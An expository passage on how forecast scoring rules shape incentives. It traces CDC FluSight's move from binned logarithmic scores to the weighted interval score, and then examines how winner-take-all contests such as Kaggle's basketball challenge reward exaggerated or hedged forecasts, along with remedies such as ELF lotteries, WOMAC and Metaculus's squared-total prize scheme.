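Reich and colleagues, including Dave Osthus, a developer of the Los Alamos model, replied in the journal that had published a shorter version of Bracher's criticism. They had seen no such manipulation, and they found that using the proper score changed the models' relative standing little. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* reports that most of the individual models in a large FluSight collaboration had been tuned to the ordinary logarithmic score, but that the collaboration had tuned its ensembles, which combine the forecasts of several models, to the multibin score. This probably left little room for distortion, because tuning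 an ensemble changes only the weight given to each model.

The reply is good evidence that past rankings were sound, but it is weaker as a defence of the rule. Rankings would hardly change if nobody had yet exploited the rule, and Bracher had now published a way to do so. CDC returned to crediting only the correct bin in 2019–20, a change that *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes to this exchange. CDC kept the floor of −10, so the new score was still not quite proper, but a team could gain only by reporting zero for bins with a probability below about 0.0001.

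### From bins to intervals

During the COVID-19 pandemic, deaths and hospital admissions varied so much between places and weeks that forecasters working in a hurry could not agree on a sensible set of bins. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the United States, instead asked each team for a median and 11 intervals, whose chances of containing the outcome ranged from 10% to 98%.

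Bracher and Reich, by then co-authors, explained with two colleagues how to score such forecasts. Let α be the chance that the outcome falls outside an interval, with half of it on each side. The interval's score is

width + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the interval,

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. The weighted interval score multiplies each interval's score by α/2, adds them up, adds half the distance between the median and the outcome, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus one half. Lower is better.

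Suppose a team forecasts a median of 150 admissions and gives a single 80% prediction interval of 100 to 200. If there are 170 admissions, the interval score is 100 and the weighted score is (10 + 10)/1.5, or 13.3. If there are 230, the interval score is 100 + 10 × 30 = 400 and the weighted score is (40 + 40)/1.5, or 53.3.

The factor 2/α encourages the team to report the interval it believes. Raising the upper end of this interval by one admission adds 1 to its width, but reduces the penalty by 10 whenever the outcome lies above it. These effects balance when the chance of a higher outcome is 10%, which is where the upper end of an 80% interval lies if it matches the team's beliefs. With many intervals, the weighted score approximates the continuous ranked probability score, so it also rewards near misses.

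The logarithmic score could not easily be adapted to forecasts given as prediction intervals, because the intervals do not show how quickly probability falls off beyond the widest one. Bracher and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated model covering more than 50 states and territories would have about one outcome a week outside its 98% intervals. Scorers would have to guess the probabilities of these outcomes, which affect the average logarithmic score most.

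Bracher and colleagues also think that when officials have to act on a forecast, its score should reflect how far it was from the outcome. In one of their examples, they compare a forecast with a mean of 60 hospital beds and a sharper one with a mean of 80, when patients turn out to need 190. The logarithmic score, where higher is better, slightly favours the lower forecast, by −9.37 to −9.69, because it was more spread out. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, favours the higher forecast, by 88.9 to 105.3 according to their 2022 *Correction*. A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds under the higher forecast and 118 under the lower one. Ten more beds would have helped, but the hospital would have been badly short either way. They concede that the logarithmic score may be the better choice where a single misguided forecast has very serious consequences.

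When 26 models from FluSight's 2016–17 season were rescored, the same three models ranked highest on every score. The ranks of two others varied widely between scores. Their central estimates were quite accurate, but they left too little probability for unusual outcomes, so they did very badly on the ordinary logarithmic score and fairly well on the rest. A defender of the logarithmic rule would say that it revealed a fault that the other scores did not.

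FluSight adopted the weighted interval score in 2021–22, when it began to forecast weekly hospital admissions from influenza. This score needs no bins, but it depends on the scale of the counts. On the original scale, a forecast of 200 when the outcome is 400 receives a hundred times the penalty of a forecast of 2 when the outcome is 4. Bracher and colleagues had defended this weighting for COVID-19 deaths, but it lets large states dominate the average. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* therefore took logarithms of the counts before scoring, so that both errors receive roughly the same penalty. Once the bins are fixed, the logarithmic score does not depend on the scale, since relabelling the bins leaves their probabilities unchanged.

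*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, June 2026) reviewed ten seasons of forecasts. It used the exponentiated logarithmic score for the seasons up to 2019–20 and the weighted interval score, relative to a baseline and on a logarithmic scale, for those from 2021–22 to 2024–25. CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every season. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, and this association was statistically significant in four seasons.

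In the earlier seasons, statistical models generally beat both machine learning models and models of how the disease spreads, but they had no consistent advantage in the later ones. The reason is hard to identify because FluSight changed its target and its score at the same time, and the teams and their models also changed. Scoring the older forecasts with the weighted interval score, as Bracher and colleagues did for 2016–17, would at least show how much of the difference came from the change in score.

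## Contests that pay only the best score, and the basketball example

A proper score encourages honesty only in forecasters who want a high score, but contestants often want a prize instead. In 2017 Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts data science contests, invited forecasts of the US men's college basketball tournament. Contestants gave a probability for every possible pairing of teams before the games began, and each could submit two entries. About 440 took part, and the top five won prizes.

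The winner, the statistician Andrew Landgraf, aimed to finish in the top five rather than to submit the most accurate forecast. Landgraf modelled the games and what rivals would submit, then searched for the entries most likely to win a prize (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, 2021). Landgraf's estimates, quoted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), come from 10,000 simulations of the tournament and the rival entries. They give the plain forecast a 15% chance of a prize and the optimised pair of entries a 25% chance. Some of that gain may come from having a second entry.

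Kaggle ranked the entries by log loss, which is the average logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so lower is better (*Using Experts' Opinions in Machine Learning Tasks*, 2020). Two regular contestants, Pleuss and Turner, write in *Model Deep Dive* that Kaggle switched to the Brier score in 2023. Kaggle still used the Brier score in 2026, when LaRock counted 3,485 entries (*Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, 2026).

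Landgraf was unusually systematic, but cruder gambles were already common. Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th of 341 in the 2015 contest, advised others to adjust their predictions by hand for a few games, and noted that most of the top and bottom teams had done this. The winner's log loss that year was 0.439 and the median was 0.489. Suppose a contestant with the median score had picked four evenly matched games out of 63 and claimed near certainty in each. If all four picks were right, which happens one time in 16, the contestant's log loss would fall by 0.044, almost all of the 0.050 gap to first place.

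### Why the harsh penalty does not deter

Witkowski and colleagues explain the incentive with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and the second reports 0.9. If the first forecaster honestly reports 0.8, they win only if the event doesn't happen, so they believe their chance of winning is 0.2. If they report anything above 0.9, they win whenever the event happens, so they believe their chance is 0.8. The table gives the logarithmic scores for several reports.

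| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score | Chance of beating the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.91 | −0.09 | −2.41 | −0.56 | 0.8 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | −6.91 | −1.38 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | minus infinity | minus infinity | 0.8 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for false certainty has no limit. But in a contest that pays only the best score, a forecaster who loses by an infinite margin is no worse off than one who loses by a tenth of a point, since neither gets a prize.

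The rival can respond in the same way. If both claim certainty and a coin toss breaks the tie, each has an even chance of winning. Neither gains by reporting a lower probability, since that forecaster would then win only if the event didn't happen. The organiser learns only which outcome each thinks more likely, as on an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

The last column would be the same under the Brier score, because with one yes-or-no event, every strictly proper rule gives the better score to whoever put more probability on the actual outcome. Kaggle's change of scoring rule therefore did not remove the incentive. LaRock refuses to adjust a model's forecasts by hand, arguing that this always worsens the Brier score on average. That is correct if the model's probabilities are right, but the contestant with the best expected score may not have the best chance of a prize.

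### When the score still counts for something

Many forecasters care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled a forecaster whose reward combines a proper score with a bonus for beating a rival. They found that such a forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their actual beliefs.

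A simple case shows how much. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to the bonus, worth one point, and to a quadratic score of 1 minus the squared distance between report and outcome, where higher is better. They think the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever happens. A report of r then beats the rival with probability r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. For a forecaster who believes p, the best report is

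r = 2p − ½,

cut off at 0 and 1. Someone who believes 0.7 therefore reports 0.9.

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that this exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. In the example, events forecast at 90% happen only 70% of the time. A decision maker who understands the incentive can undo the exaggeration by calculating p = r/2 + ¼, which turns 0.9 back into 0.7. But forecasters report 1 for every belief of 0.75 or higher, so no correction can recover which of those beliefs they held. To encourage forecasters to cooperate, Lichtendahl and Winkler also designed strictly proper joint scoring rules based on sharing business among them.

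Bickel notes that their analysis covered two forecasters under the quadratic rule, so the exaggeration comes from the prize and not from the logarithm. He also asks whether some rules resist the effects of competition better than others, but leaves the question open. In the simple case above, replacing the quadratic score with the logarithmic one reduces the exaggeration. The forecaster who believes 0.7 reports only about 0.77, and no one who is less than certain reports 1. The comparison depends on how many points the bonus is worth, but the logarithmic rule's harsh penalty deters exaggeration by a forecaster who still cares about the score. As the bonus grows, the best report moves towards 1 again, and in a winner-take-all contest the penalty no longer deters exaggeration.

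### Choosing the winner by lottery

A contest is strictly incentive compatible if an honest report gives each forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic contest meets this standard. With one event and the rivals' reports fixed, a report can lead to only four results: winning whatever happens, never winning, winning only if the event happens, or winning only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible reports, so an honest one must often give the same chance of winning as others. The example of 0.8 and 0.9 shows that such contests reward dishonesty, which the theorem alone does not show.

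Their solution is a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. With n forecasters and a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* introduced the idea of comparing each forecaster with the average of the others, and uses it to determine payments. Forecasters cannot change the others' scores, so they can improve their chance of winning only by raising their own expected score, which requires honest forecasts.

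Under the quadratic score used above, the earlier reports of 0.8 and 0.9 score 0.96 and 0.99 if the event happens, so the first forecaster wins with probability 0.485. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.19, and the first forecaster wins with probability 0.585. The forecaster who believes 0.8 therefore expects to win with probability 0.505 by reporting honestly. Claiming certainty would lower this to 0.485.

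Under ELF, however, luck mostly decides who wins. When there are several events, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them, and with n forecasters, no one's chance can exceed 2/n. Among 441 entrants, even a perfect forecaster would win less than 0.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no other incentive-compatible contest with two forecasters and one event picks the more accurate forecaster more often.

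When there are many independent events, a variant called I-ELF does better. It holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

Under I-ELF, the better forecaster may need a very large number of events to become the likely winner. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.8, and one forecaster always reports 0.8 while the other always reports 0.9. The first forecaster needs about 10,000 events to have an 84% chance of the prize under I-ELF. In an ordinary contest where both reported these beliefs honestly, that forecaster would reach 84% after about 63 events, the number of games in a 64-team tournament.

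I-ELF also guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the events are independent. Basketball doesn't fit this assumption well. As Arfa points out, a low-ranked team that wins its first two games was probably better than people thought, so forecasters should raise their estimate of its chances in the next one.

Neither lottery can use the logarithmic score as it stands. If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.001 and it happens, their logarithmic scores differ by 6.7, and the ELF formula would give the first a "probability" of winning of 3.8. Another formula would not solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues' Theorem 5 shows that if a contest is strictly incentive compatible, treats all entrants alike, and has chances of winning that change smoothly with the reports, it cannot always give the forecaster with the higher expected logarithmic score the better chance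 of winning.

An organiser could clip the forecasts at 0.001 and 0.999 and rescale the logarithmic score to run from 0 to 1, but the rule would no longer be strictly proper. Rescaling also shrinks ordinary differences in score, so the honest forecaster in the example would win with probability 0.503 instead of 0.505.

### How much distortion to expect

Bickel's exam data suggest that competition may matter less in practice than in theory. The students knew they were competing for grades, yet their reports were mostly well calibrated. But Bickel stressed in the course that honesty was the best policy, never mentioned competition, and wondered whether this had helped. The students also had much more to lose than Kaggle's contestants, since their points counted towards a grade even if they did not come first. The data are therefore weak evidence about winner-take-all contests.

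Even in an ordinary contest with many events, a forecaster who is far ahead does better by hedging, which means reporting probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) showed this mathematically in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Their result contradicts a common defence of these contests, that gambling stops helping when there are enough events. Aldous (2019) took this view of the long run in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, while accepting that honesty is not the best strategy for someone who only wants to win.

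Suppose there are 32 yes-or-no events, and the leader knows that one side has a 90% chance in each. The rivals know nothing and always report 50%. Under the quadratic rule, a leader who honestly reports 90% wins if the unlikely side occurs in at most 9 events. A leader who reports 70% has a worse expected score but wins with up to 12 such events. Hedging this way lowers the chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. The gain is tiny, but a leader who only wants the prize loses nothing by hedging, and the organiser receives forecasts that are wrong by 20 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues proved that this incentive remains no matter how many events there are.

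They studied only the quadratic rule, but the logarithmic rule creates the same incentive in this example, where the honest leader survives 8 surprises and the hedging leader survives 12. Hedging also complicates Lichtendahl and Winkler's correction, because a decision maker who assumed that contestants exaggerate would move the leader's 70% even closer to 50%.

Monroe and colleagues also found a case that supports ordinary contests. Two rivals will report roughly what they believe if both might win and each is unsure enough about the other's skill and the outcomes. The researchers expect this to apply when the number of events is modest, because after many events the weaker forecaster has no real chance of winning. The basketball contest has few games and plenty of uncertainty, but it has hundreds of entrants, and the proof covers only two.

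Distorted forecasts may even be useful if the organiser plans to average them. Witkowski and colleagues describe a 2013 model by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Forecasters in the model have both shared public information and private information. If 100 forecasters each give half the weight to the same newspaper report and half to something only they have seen, the average still gives the newspaper half the weight, although the 100 private observations together should get far more. Contestants partly correct this when they exaggerate their private information. Witkowski and colleagues reply that there are methods of combining forecasts that consistently beat simple averaging and can take advantage of honest reports.

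Even without any distortion, a single contest is a poor test of skill. Pleuss and Turner came second of 707 in 2021, then 430th of 930 in 2022 with almost the same model. *Using Experts' Opinions in Machine Learning Tasks* found that the model that won in 2019 would have come 349th of 934 in 2018 and 88th of 441 in 2017.

### Reducing luck and sharing the prize

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) proposed *WOMAC* (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd) to reduce the role of luck without a lottery. They know of no significant contest that has used ELF, and they think organisers dislike choosing winners at random. WOMAC compares each forecast with a combined forecast from the most accurate other contestants instead of with the outcome. They prefer to combine forecasts by taking a simple average of the best performers, and using about the top 5% worked best. If an event with a 5% chance happens,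 a forecaster who said 6% is no longer penalised for bad luck, because the best rivals probably said something similar.

In two past tournaments, WOMAC scores predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions better than ordinary squared errors did. One tournament had 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, and the other had 304 forecasters and 58 questions. These results are good evidence that WOMAC measures skill more efficiently, but data from past contests cannot show how people would behave under a new rule.

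The case that WOMAC improves incentives is less direct. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about forecasters' errors, forecasters would do best to report honestly when their rivals did, if a contest could score forecasts against the true probabilities. WOMAC only estimates those probabilities, and they did not analyse its own incentives. WOMAC could also penalise a forecaster who knows something the best rivals have missed, since that forecaster's reports would be far from the average.

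Organisers can also weaken the incentive by dividing the prize. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, criticised tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus because rewards for the top few places encouraged people to distort their forecasts and withhold information. Metaculus changed its tournament prizes in March 2024. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that a forecaster's Peer score on a question is 100 times the average difference between their logarithmic score and everyone else's. Metaculus adds up these scores over the tournament and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each total, with nothing for negative totals. It limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, and its competition rules allow each person only one entry.

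In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains that prizes proportional to forecasters' point totals would have spread the money too thinly. Squaring the totals first would have given the best forecaster an average of 21% of the money in past tournaments, compared with 41% under the old rule. In one Metaculus tournament, the leader earned $9,658 for 4,020 points, while the runner-up earned $4,477 for 2,737 points.

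Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Squaring still rewards some risk, because the expected square of a total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance. If a good forecaster averages 20 points per question with a standard deviation of 60, the variance accounts for nearly half of the expected square with 10 questions, but only about 8% with 100. A strong forecaster therefore has little reason to gamble in a long tournament. A forecaster who expects a total near zero still has reason to gamble, because a negative total is no worse than a total of zero.
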